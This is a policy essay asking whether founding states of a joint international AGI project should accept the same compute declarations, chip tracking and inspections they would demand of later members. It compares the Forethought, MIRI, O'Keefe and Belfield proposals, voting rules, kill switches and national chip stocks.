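# Should the founders of a joint AGI project accept the checks they demand of new members?

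## What would be checked, and what would equal treatment mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do the whole range of work that people do with their minds. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, defines it as systems that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. In a joint AGI project, several governments would sponsor and oversee an attempt to build such a system. Today competing private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI. Supporters of a joint project would rather have a single developer that can slow down when the work becomes dangerous, and that no one country controls.

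Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single project should develop advanced AI and that its member states should ban all other advanced AI development. Later proposals name particular countries, and so divide them into founders, which set up the project and write its rules, and entrants, which apply or join afterwards. Forethought's founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a European plan, starts with the EU and its close neighbours in the European Economic Area, with partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, and leaves room for later members in separate tiers. The same country can therefore be a founder under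 one plan and an entrant under another. The United States is first on Forethought's list but is not among the first members that CFG names.

No joint AGI project exists. The nearest thing is a European research laboratory, still a long way from a monopoly on AGI, that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It pools public computing capacity and private investment, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years.

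Some governments have also begun to discuss verification without a joint project. Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that in September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards for AI and verify compliance. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. The body would supervise developers but would not build AI itself.

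Members of a joint project would promise to stop training the largest models on their own. They would need verification because a government that kept this promise while another secretly broke it would have given up its own programme for nothing. Founders might therefore require new members to declare their computing power, let the founders track their chips, and admit the founders' inspectors.

### The three checks

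A compute declaration is a state's own report of its AI chips, data centres and large training runs ("compute" means computing power). It proves very little on its own, since a state that means to cheat will leave out the incriminating part. It is useful because it commits the state to an account that others can test. If an inspector finds a data centre missing from the declaration, that is a breach, and the inspector need not prove what its machines were doing.

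A declaration can also help show that a data centre has not carried out a forbidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called "compute accounting", in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and verifiers confirm the entries. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

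Suppose the limit on a training run is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, or FLOP, the level above which Forethought's draft would require approval and oversight. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common unit of computing capacity, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training achieves 40% of that, a run at the limit takes roughly 690 million chip-hours. A state with 100,000 such chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. If verifiers confirm harmless uses for 300 million of them, the remaining 576 million are too few to reach the limit. But if the state also has 20,000 undeclared chips, the unexplained total rises to about 750 million, which is enough for a run at the limit, so the verifiers' checks no longer rule one out.

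So the accounting is only as good as the list of chips, and keeping that list accurate requires chip tracking, which means recording where AI chips are and who holds them. Scher and Thiergart would first locate the chips, at the factory or through self-reporting and inspection, and then keep them under watch. Inspectors could count the chips and leave cameras behind. A more technical option is a device on the chip that answers signals from servers around the world; the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from that server. This might reveal only a general location, which makes it easier for a government to accept. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's position.

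Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips, rather than just looking for secret data centres, because hidden sites may be hard to detect and advances in distributed training allow many separate sites to work as one. Chips, by contrast, come from a narrow supply chain with few producers. But tracking doesn't show how chips are used. A chip can be exactly where the register lists it and still be used for a forbidden run. Tracking also misses smuggled chips and chips acquired before the register began.

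On-site inspectors can compare the racks with the declaration and, with more access, have a sample of the declared work rerun on computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, whereas most of the technical methods need years of development. Challenge inspections, made at short notice at a suspected site, can cover places that the state did not list. Inspectors still have to know where to go, and they see little of what happens after they leave.

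According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), verifiers have to establish that a state's declared uses of computing power are what it claims, and that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centres. The state makes its claims in the declaration, and inspectors test them at known sites. Tracking helps most in finding hidden sites, because a chip that drops out of the register gives inspectors something to look for. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images as a supplement. They also note that a refusal to cooperate can count as evidence of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation.

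The combination has limits. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, determined states could get round checks built into chips or attached to them. Their methods also concern efforts that run thousands of chips for months, rather than smaller ones.

### Duties, inspecting rights and four arrangements

Verification is reciprocal if these checks apply to founders and entrants alike, and one-sided if founders are exempt or face much lighter ones. "Reciprocal" is still ambiguous, because there are two things that members could hold equally.

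Equal duties mean that every member must accept the same checks, whoever carries them out. Equal inspecting rights mean that every member may take part in, or ask for, the inspection of every other member. A coalition can have equal duties without equal inspecting rights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is an example, though its draft agreement would halt the most advanced AI instead of building it jointly. All parties would accept verification, but the United States and China would get special support for their own verification efforts.

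Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

| Arrangement | Who faces checks | Who inspects | Equal duties? | Equal inspecting rights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders exempt | Entrants | Founders, or staff who answer to them | No | No |
| Founder-run inspection | All members | Founders | Yes | No |
| Independent agency | All members | The agency's own staff | Yes | Only if any member may ask for an inspection |
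| Shared inspectorate | All members | Agency staff together with inspectors from every member | Yes | Yes |

Inspection run by the founders is not fully equal, even if inspectors visit every data centre and every state files the same forms. Entrants never see inside a founder's building and have to take the founders' word for what is there.

Even the same checks for everyone may not amount to equal treatment, because members have different opportunities to cheat. A founder that hosts the project's data centres has the project's chips on its soil by agreement. Counting the chips and tracking their location can't rule out that the host is using them for itself, or has copied the model that the project trained on them. Because of this danger, Forethought wants all founders to hold kill switches, and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to be split among them. An entrant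 without a project data centre has no such opportunity. It could run an undeclared national programme, but declarations, tracking and inspections of national sites are designed to find that.

An identical checklist would therefore test closely for the entrant's most likely violation and largely miss the host's. Equal treatment is better understood as blocking the kinds of cheating open to each member. For a host, this means keeping records of what the project's chips ran and who had access to the weights. These checks on the project's own data centres should be added to the ordinary ones and don't justify lighter checks at home, because a founder with a large AI industry can also run a secret national programme and has more chips to run it on.

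### A founder and an entrant over one year

Farland and Estmark are two imaginary states. Farland is a founder. It hosts a project data centre with the capacity of 400,000 H100s, and its companies and ministries own another 300,000. Estmark joins on 1 January and declares 100,000 chips, worth about $3 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Both states cheat, and they do so in the same way in each version of the example. Estmark leaves 20,000 chips off its declaration. In August, Farland's defence ministry takes over a tenth of the project's chips for a month, and one of its officials copies the project's newest model.

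Estmark faces much the same checks under all four arrangements. In March, someone compares its declaration with the chip makers' sales records and notices that a consignment went to a trading company and then vanished. In May, inspectors count the chips at the declared sites and install cameras. In October, a challenge inspection of a warehouse finds the missing 20,000 chips, if the tip was good and nobody has moved them. The arrangements differ in whose inspectors come and in what happens to Farland.

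If founders are exempt, Farland files no declaration and receives no inspection visits. Its August diversion uses some 30 million chip-hours, and nobody outside reads the log that would show it. Other founders may hear something from their own staff on the project, but Estmark probably won't. In October, Estmark has to answer for its warehouse before Farland, even though no one has examined what Farland did in August.

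Under founder-run inspection, Farland files its declaration in January like everyone else, and a team from another founder arrives in September. If the team reads the project's usage logs, it finds 30 million chip-hours that match no project job. The founders then have to decide whom to tell. They depend on Farland's data centre and a scandal would embarrass them all, so they must be tempted to settle the matter quietly, and Estmark might learn only that Farland passed.

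An independent agency would send its own staff to both countries and, if its rules are well designed, report to the whole membership. Estmark would then read about the gap in Farland's logs in the same report that describes its own warehouse. The founders could still influence the inspections in their own favour. Much of the expertise on very large data centres is in the countries that run them, so founders' nationals may fill the agency's posts. And if only a board with a founder majority can order a challenge inspection, Estmark may have suspicions about Farland but no way to get them investigated.

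Under a shared inspectorate, an engineer from Estmark is on the team that inspects Farland's data centre in September, so Estmark no longer depends on someone else's report. But the engineer might also work for Estmark's intelligence service, so Farland would want rules or technical methods that let the team confirm the logs without seeing models or code. Estmark has reason to want the same protection, and would have wanted it under the other three arrangements too, because foreign inspectors entered its buildings in all of them.

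Under all four arrangements, inspectors who looked only at chips would miss the copied model, because copying takes almost no computing and leaves no chip-hours unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep a model's weights from leaving the data centre, together with close monitoring of the site. Here the site is Farland's, so the monitoring works only if the people doing it don't answer to Farland.

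### Three tests

There are three tests for comparing the arrangements. The first is entrants' acceptance, meaning whether a state like Estmark would sign and keep cooperating once the inspectors arrived. The second is founders' security, which covers the military and commercial secrets that Farland would expose to inspectors and the danger to Farland from a rival programme that inspectors missed. The third is the coalition's legitimacy, meaning whether its members and outside states accept its right to make rules about AGI.

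A government can accept rules without considering them legitimate. Estmark might sign because it needs access to the project's technology, and still think the rules unjust. It would then have little reason to declare the 20,000 chips in its warehouse.

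## Do current proposals for joint AI projects bind their founders?

Under the main drafts, founders and new members have to follow much the same rules on training runs and chips. But founders have an advantage when someone suspects a violation and the members have to decide whether to inspect the site or punish the offender.

No published paper seems to focus on the difference between founders and entrants. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for AI agreements, groups the proposed measures by the problem each would address and leaves out proposals on institutional design. The best evidence is therefore in the clauses of the drafts.

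### Forethought: one duty, very unequal votes

Forethought's draft treaty requires approval and oversight for the largest training runs in every member country. These requirements apply to the United States as much as to a country that joins ten years later. The oversight is meant to confirm that a model isn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research.

The text barely explains how anyone would check compliance. It contains a promise to accept "oversight" but does not provide for compute declarations, a chip register or inspectors. It also sets no penalties for members. The members would presumably have to settle these matters later by vote, so the voting rules may matter more than the duty to accept oversight.

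Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders together hold 15%. Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, which are those outside the project that have verifiably kept to the training limit and haven't attacked a member. The remaining 23% is for sale to entrants and companies, though companies get no vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, which include enforcement and amendments to the treaty, need two-thirds. Approving a training run is not listed as a major decision, so as the text stands, the United States could approve its own run and reject an entrant's without anyone else's support.

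If a member is accused of a secret run and the project votes on enforcement, no clause stops that member from voting. The table shows what different groups could achieve in such a vote. Its last column adds the condition that two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, must also agree. This condition appears in Forethought's summary of the plan but not in the treaty text.

| Who votes for enforcement | Share of votes | Two-thirds of votes? | Six of nine founders? |
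|---|---|---|---|
| All nine founders and nobody else | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | No | Yes |
| The United States and all non-founders | 85% | Yes | No |
| All non-founders and no founder | 33% | No | No |

If the United States is accused, all the other members together fall far short of the votes needed to act against it. If an entrant is accused, the founders can act without any entrants' votes, but their 67% exceeds the required two-thirds by only a third of a percentage point. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% evenly, each would have a little under 1.9%, and one abstention would leave the founders needing entrants' votes. The smaller founders don't share the American immunity. If Germany were accused and voted no, the other founders would have about 65% and would need only a little support from entrants to act against it.

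If the accused member couldn't vote, entrants would go from having no influence over a case against the United States to deciding it. Action would then take two-thirds of the remaining 48 points, which is 32. The other founders have 15, so at least 17 would have to come from entrants.

The summary's extra condition would help the smaller founders. The United States and the entrants could no longer combine against them, and any four founders could block any major decision. But the condition would give entrants nothing, and the United States would keep its veto.

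The condition matters more than it appears from the table, because these sums count every share as a vote. Companies can't vote, and the project would sell the 23% in stages. The draft doesn't make clear whether unsold and non-voting shares count towards the total. If they don't, the United States has two-thirds by itself whenever the voting shares total 78 points or fewer. Before the project sells any of the 23%, only 77 points have owners, and the United States holds 67.5% of them. It could then punish any other member without an ally under the treaty text alone, but under the summary's condition it would still have to persuade five other founders.

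Forethought accepts a US majority for the sake of feasibility. The United States already dominates AI, and the most likely alternative to a joint project is American domination without partners. The model is Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes. New members could never hold more than 17% between them, and the US share could never fall below 50.5%. But the most important decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans, and in practice members took most decisions unanimously. The terms were also temporary, and new agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the US vote at 40%.

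Intelsat is good evidence that founders can give up privileges, but weaker evidence that they would do so over AGI. Its important decisions included budgets, contracts and launches, which members can agree on much more easily than on whether the largest member has cheated. Under the AGI draft, permanent arrangements could also wait until five years after AGI exists or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might need its partners far less than when it signed.

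Joining late would also weaken entrants' bargaining position. Forethought suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach the United States, so that they can bargain harder. Entrants would buy their shares one by one, after the bargaining is over.

### Kill switches and split weights

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Forethought worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once they had produced AGI. Inspectors could report the seizure, but the United States could then vote down any response. Forethought therefore adds kill switches and split weights, which don't depend on weighted votes.

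If the United States seized a data centre in Texas, Japan could, in principle, shut the centre down with its kill switch. Forethought doesn't specify whether a founder could do this alone. If one could, any founder could also halt the project over an unrelated quarrel. If several had to agree, the switch would be harder to abuse but slower to use.

The other device protects the model's weights, which the project would split and encrypt so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. A rogue government would need the cooperation of five other founders. This rule treats the founders more equally than any other part of the plan. The United States counts as one founder out of nine, the same as New Zealand, despite its 52% of the equity.

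Both devices have to work inside the country they are meant to restrain. The host's police and soldiers control the building, and the host's engineers might disconnect the switch before anyone pressed it. Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than a running one, because the chips need the weights in usable form to run it. Special hardware might keep the weights secret even from whoever controls the building, but Forethought proposes the split only "if technically feasible". Neither device would restrain a secret national programme with its own chips and model.

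The other founders would also need to know that something was wrong before they used the kill switch, so the switch can replace a vote on enforcement but not inspection. If Farland's defence ministry borrowed a tenth of the project's chips for a month, as in the earlier example, no one would use the switch unless someone had read the logs.

New members would not hold a switch or part of the weights. The current treaty text does not include either device or the six-founder condition, so a government that signed it would accept the American veto without the safeguards Forethought designed to offset it.

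### MIRI's draft: two founders that check each other

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, is designed for a halt, but it is much more detailed than Forethought's on how governments would check one another. Its obvious founders are the United States and China, which would make up the Executive Council that runs the agreement. They could admit others, though MIRI's *Summary* describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just the two.

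The basic duties are strict and apply to every party. No party may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Each party must put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, list its chips in a register within 120 days, and update the register at least every 90 days. The United States and China would file the same forms as everyone else and accept continuous monitoring at the declared sites.

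Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site inspectors representing the United States and China, and either country's inspectors could refuse, wherever the run takes place. This makes the check reciprocal between the two founders, since an American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature to train a medium-sized model in California, just as a Chinese company would need an American inspector's signature to train one in Shanghai.

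For countries other than the United States and China, the checks work in only one direction. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. A Brazilian university might need American and Chinese inspectors on campus before it could train a model, but Brazil would have no matching right to approve training runs in either country.

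#### Could a founder veto an inspection of itself?

The wording of Article X subjects founders to challenge inspections, but the United States and China could each block one. Any party may request an inspection if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. The Executive Council must then approve the request by consensus, and under Article III a proposal fails without it. No clause makes a council member stand aside when the suspected site is on its own territory, so the United States could refuse an inspection in Nevada and China could refuse one in Inner Mongolia. Either could also block an inspection in a third country.

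If the council approves an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. The host and the party that requested the inspection must agree on the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets each member request an inspection of any site in another member's territory. Their draft keeps the right to request an inspection, but the visit can go ahead only if both founders consent.

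Under Article XI, the council decides whether a party has violated the agreement, and it can respond by ordering extra monitoring, requiring the party to give up hardware or calling for sanctions. Since the council works by consensus, a founder can also block any ruling against itself.

Much of the monitoring doesn't require a challenge inspection, so the veto wouldn't block it. Foreign inspectors would already be at the declared data centres. But a secret programme would probably be at an undeclared site, which routine monitoring wouldn't reach.

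Each founder could also investigate its rival using satellites and spies, and the agreement's technical body would have to give both founders all the information it received. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. As a last resort, Article XII lets any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project take "protective actions", which range from cyber-sabotage to military strikes. The council reviews these only afterwards, so the suspected founder can't veto them in advance.

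Much of the restraint on the founders would therefore come from intelligence services and the threat of force. This might be enough for China and the United States. On paper, an entrant has the same right to protective action, but it is hard to imagine Estmark using it against either founder. Estmark would have to rely on one founder to catch the other. If the two agreed to break the limits together, or to ignore each other's violations, Estmark would have no official body left to appeal to.

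In return, the council members would pay the regular budget. In a separate post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI argues that founders could also do much of the early monitoring, when it costs most, and offer entrants technical help and access to computing clusters. Smaller states might reasonably prefer this to sharing the inspections and costs equally, but they would have to rely on the founders for evidence about the founders' own conduct.

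#### Lighter checks at sensitive sites

Article VII could also allow special treatment. The technical body would choose verification methods for each data centre based on how likely it is to be used for AI and how much it matters to national security. Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors.

Scher and colleagues propose different monitoring protocols partly because a data centre that once trained the most advanced models needs closer attention than one that never could. They also argue that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, so a less invasive method could make the agreement easier for governments to accept. But they admit that different protocols could damage the agreement if governments see them as unfair.

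The clause applies to every party, so Estmark could ask for gentler treatment of its own defence ministry. But Article III gives the United States and China a veto over the technical body's decisions. China could therefore block a decision to send foreign inspectors into one of its military data centres, while Estmark could only argue against a similar decision. A founder could meet all its formal duties and still face much lighter checks at the sites that worry other countries most.

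### Would an outside agency do better?

Two proposals from 2024 give a larger role to an international agency. Both borrow from the nuclear field and begin with the United States and its allies.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that members regulate their own AI companies to a common safety standard, share the benefits of AI, and keep dangerous capabilities away from countries outside the group. An international organisation would send experts to check members' compliance, and members would also assess one another. Both methods could apply to founders and entrants alike. O'Keefe also expects the most influential members, such as the United States, to use intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy against states that fall short, but weaker members can't do much of that in return.

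O'Keefe acknowledges that the scheme probably works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. It may be harder to get a government to regulate AI that it develops itself, and governments may also go easy on their national champions. These doubts apply especially to a joint AGI project, because it would be a government undertaking from the start and its founders would be regulating themselves.

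Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, separates the inspector from the developer more clearly. There would be four institutions:

- national regulation of the most advanced AI;
- an International AI Agency to set standards and monitor compliance;
- a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states that meet the agency's standards could import large quantities of advanced chips;
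- a joint project between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies.

Belfield suggests that the agency could oversee the joint project, including the transfer of its models to licensed bodies in member countries. This proposal comes closest to the independent agency in the earlier table. A new member might at least learn about the project's conduct from someone other than the founders.

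Inside the project, though, the allies would have even less formal power than under Forethought's plan. Belfield thinks the US government would most likely make the decisions and notify or consult the others. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security services would protect them. Allies could complain or withdraw, and Belfield expects this to have some effect because the United States would want their money, talent and chip industries. But this influence would depend on bargaining, so countries with little to withhold would have little influence.

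The inspections are also a long way off. Belfield puts trial audits of data centres in the last of the agency's five phases, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no model agreement on inspections until thirteen years after its founding. Belfield mentions oversight of the joint project itself only briefly, and does not say who would order an inspection or what would happen after a bad report.

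Rivals might see more of the project than allies that join late. Belfield suggests that the project could share redacted safety tests with adversaries, and even become the main site for the kind of verification used in arms control, to reassure them that it was no threat. Adversaries need reassurance because they might sabotage or attack the project. A member that has already joined poses no such danger, so the founders have less reason to be open with it.

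Belfield also expects the chip agreement to draw a complaint often made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. The treaty's nuclear-armed members let inspectors into only the civilian sites they offer. Belfield names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both large importers of chips, as countries that might resent such a division.

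### Can a chip ban discipline a country that makes the chips?

O'Keefe and Belfield rely on much the same penalty. A country that breaks the rules loses access to advanced chips. This is a serious threat to an importer, but a founder may help decide who gets the chips.

No founder makes AI chips entirely alone. American companies design most of them, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures around 90% of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory. In theory, the other countries in the chain could cut off the United States. Forethought lists this among the threats those countries could use to get the United States to join a project in the first place.

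Allies would find it difficult to carry out a threat to withhold their resources from the United States. Belfield finds such a threat only partly credible against an America that insists on going alone, because the East Asian countries rely on the United States for their defence against China. The same dependence would discourage them from acting if they caught the United States cheating. Forethought's plan adds a further difficulty by leaving Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Taiwan has perhaps the strongest hold over America's chip supply, but it could at best join later, with no kill switch and hardly any votes.

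A ban would also act slowly. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete, so a country that can't get new ones falls behind. But a country that already has enough chips may not need new ones. On the earlier assumptions, Farland could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 96 days on the 300,000 H100-equivalents that it has outside the project. Estmark's 20,000 hidden chips would need almost four years, and by then they would be badly out of date. A ban on new chips could therefore keep Estmark's secret run from being useful, but Farland would finish its run before the ban had much effect.

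A founder that built its own complete chip supply chain would be even safer from being cut off. Scher and colleagues note that China already makes some notable AI chips. O'Keefe warns that if China becomes self-sufficient, a coalition that excludes it would be much weaker. Bringing China in as a founder would solve that problem, but the coalition could no longer punish it by withholding chips.

A more promising penalty would work on chips that a country already owns. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party regularly renews a cryptographically signed permission. Scher and colleagues mention a version in which several countries would have to approve the continued operation of all new AI chips, so the others could disable the chips of a country that left the agreement. If the United States needed Dutch and Korean permission to keep its data centres running, it could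 face the same penalty as an importer.

This is still mostly a design, and existing chips don't have such locks. A founder with thousands of engineers and unlimited access to its own data centres would be the hardest kind of owner to stop from breaking them. It would also have to agree to them in advance. Scher and colleagues left the locks out of their draft, along with a suggestion that American and Chinese officials install kill switches in each other's chip clusters.

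## Whose cheating would do more damage, a founder's or an entrant's?

A founder's cheating would usually do more damage, at least if the founder is the United States, which could carry out a forbidden training run on a tiny fraction of its chips. By contrast, one argument for exempting founders is that inspections are meant to stop a technology from spreading, so inspecting founders, who already have it, would prevent nothing.

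The likely founders don't have AGI yet, but they have the most chips and the best current models, which a government would need to build AGI on its own after promising not to. If anything, this advantage is a reason to inspect them.

A better version of the argument is that a founder will get the project's model anyway, so it has little reason to risk a scandal by building another. That seems right while the founder is happy with the project, but it might not be happy if the other members wanted to slow down and it didn't, or if they refused it a military use of the model. Inspections matter most after a government has changed its mind, when its motives at signing are a poor guide to what it will do.

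### Where the chips are

The research group Epoch AI uses customs and production records to estimate which countries the world's AI chips end up in. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including the chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18% to all other countries. The American share is rising, and 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported Epoch's figure for the first half of 2026 as 78%.

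The world total is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's capacity, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the total would pass 50 million by the end of 2026. Liang's figures for July 2026, in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), imply about 44 million, though they may include unfinished sites. A cautious round figure is 40 million. If the national shares since 2022 hold for the whole stock, the United States has about 29 million H100-equivalents and China about 4 million.

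The table shows how much of this capacity would go unchecked if founders were exempt. Neither Forethought nor MIRI proposes such an exemption, and the lists of founders are only examples.

| Exempt founders | Share of world capacity exempt | Share that checks on entrants could cover |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and eight partners (Forethought's list) | 72–90% | At most 28% if China joins, 18% if it doesn't |
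| The United States and China (MIRI's council) | At least 82% | At most 18% |
| The EU and its neighbours (CFG's list) | Under 18% | Over 82% if the United States and China both join, under 18% if neither does |

An exemption for European founders would therefore leave out little of the world's capacity, while an American exemption would leave out most of it.

These figures count chips by location, and the owner may be foreign. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of it is abroad, including at Oracle's data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam. If Indonesia joined as an entrant and the United States were exempt, inspectors could visit Oracle's chips in Batam but not its chips in Texas. An American company could therefore avoid inspection by doing the work at home.

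### How large a diversion would each country need?

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the level at which Forethought's proposed oversight would begin, takes about 290 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. Those 100,000 chips would be 2% of the stock of a founder with 5 million, roughly what Google alone had at the end of 2025, and about a third of 1% of the stock of the United States as a whole.

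The next table compares the two national totals with four data centres. The American site is the largest in the world on Epoch AI's list from late November 2026. The figures for the other three come from Epoch AI's records for April and May.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | 100,000 chips as a share of the stock | Time for a 10²⁷ run using every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29 million | 0.3% | 1 day |
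| China | 4 million | 2.5% | 1 week |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 7% | 20 days |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 280,000 | 36% | 3½ months |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 | More than it has | 11 months |
| Start Campus Sines, Portugal | 32,000 | More than it has | 2½ years |

Nobody could realistically train one model on every chip in the United States, so the first two times only give a sense of scale. The times for single sites are more realistic, but they look long because Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by 8-bit operations (*AI Chip Owners*), while the 290 days assume 16-bit ones. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained in 8-bit might need only half the time.

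A large founder would also find it easier to disguise the run. Its companies already have huge numbers of chips doing other work, so it would not have to smuggle chips or build a secret site. Google and Meta, for instance, use theirs partly to choose advertisements and recommend content. If a government diverted 100,000 of these chips to the run, chip tracking would not reveal it. A small entrant that used every chip at its only large data centre would have to explain why its customers had lost service.

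Some entrants won't stay small. The United Arab Emirates has a site that Epoch AI projected would reach 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028. At that size it could complete the same run in about two weeks. China would be a very large entrant from its first day. Founders vary too, and New Zealand's computing power is surely closer to Estmark's than to that of the United States. Whether a country is a founder or an entrant is therefore a poor guide to how many chips it has.

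The result also depends on how much computing power AGI would take, because the more it requires, the more the danger comes from the biggest holders. If it took 10²⁸ FLOP, a government would need a million H100-equivalents for 290 days. The United States could set aside that many and China perhaps could, but the Malaysian site would need almost three years.

### How much error can inspectors tolerate?

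No inspection system can account for every chip, so the members would have to agree on how large an error to allow in each country's declaration. A percentage limit would hold every country to the same standard of accuracy, but it would let countries with more chips hide more of them. If the limit were 1% of the true total, the United States could leave out 290,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 100 days. An entrant with 84,000 chips could leave out 840, which would need more than ninety years for the same run.

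An equal percentage is thus very lenient towards the United States and pointlessly strict with the entrant. It also becomes more lenient every year as chip stocks grow. If the American stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's recently did, 1% of it would be about 750,000 chips.

The members should set the limit in chips. The number follows from the run they want to prevent and the time they want that run to take:

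hidden chips allowed = FLOP in the run ÷ (FLOP per chip per second × utilisation × seconds)

A limit of about 79,000 H100-equivalents would make a 10²⁷ FLOP run take at least a year. With a limit of 10,000, the run would take almost eight years in any country. The limit has to count H100-equivalents, not individual chips, because chips differ in power. According to 何, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker.

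The members need a limit for the coalition as a whole as well as one for each member, because members could pool what they hide. Twenty countries with 10,000 hidden chips each would have 200,000 between them. If they could link their sites, they could finish the run in under five months.

MIRI's draft already caps any unmonitored cluster at an absolute number, 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft's ban begins.

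The drawback of an absolute limit is that it requires the largest founder to count its chips extremely accurately. A limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is about one in 2,900 of the United States' chips, whereas an entrant the size of the Batam site could misplace 12% of its chips and stay within it.

Satellites and public records are far less accurate than the United States would need. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses both to estimate the power capacity of data centres, and puts about 80% of its estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size in the computing power of Colossus 2 could leave out 590,000 H100-equivalents. In October 2026, Epoch AI revised its figure for one Texas data centre from 509,000 to 764,000. The increase was two and a half times what the 290-day run requires, though the site was famous and nobody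 was trying to hide it. Founders therefore can't easily argue that they should skip inspections because everyone can already see their data centres.

### The case for checking only entrants

There are still serious reasons to concentrate on entrants. First, founders may already watch each other. Engineers from several countries would work in the project's data centres, and Forethought also proposes kill switches and split weights. These measures might substitute well for formal inspections of the project itself, but they would cover few of a large founder's other chips. Even if the project's American data centre were as large as Colossus 2, about 95% of American capacity would be outside it.

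The founders may also know less about an entrant's industry, and chip smuggling shows how much they could miss. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI puts the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, enough to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about six weeks. If China joined, its declaration would need very close checking.

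But finding smuggled chips takes records from both ends of the trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs figures for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Neither figure would have looked suspicious alone. If a founder that sells chips kept its own sales and stocks out of the register, inspectors would lose one side of such a comparison, and entrants' cheating would be harder to catch too.

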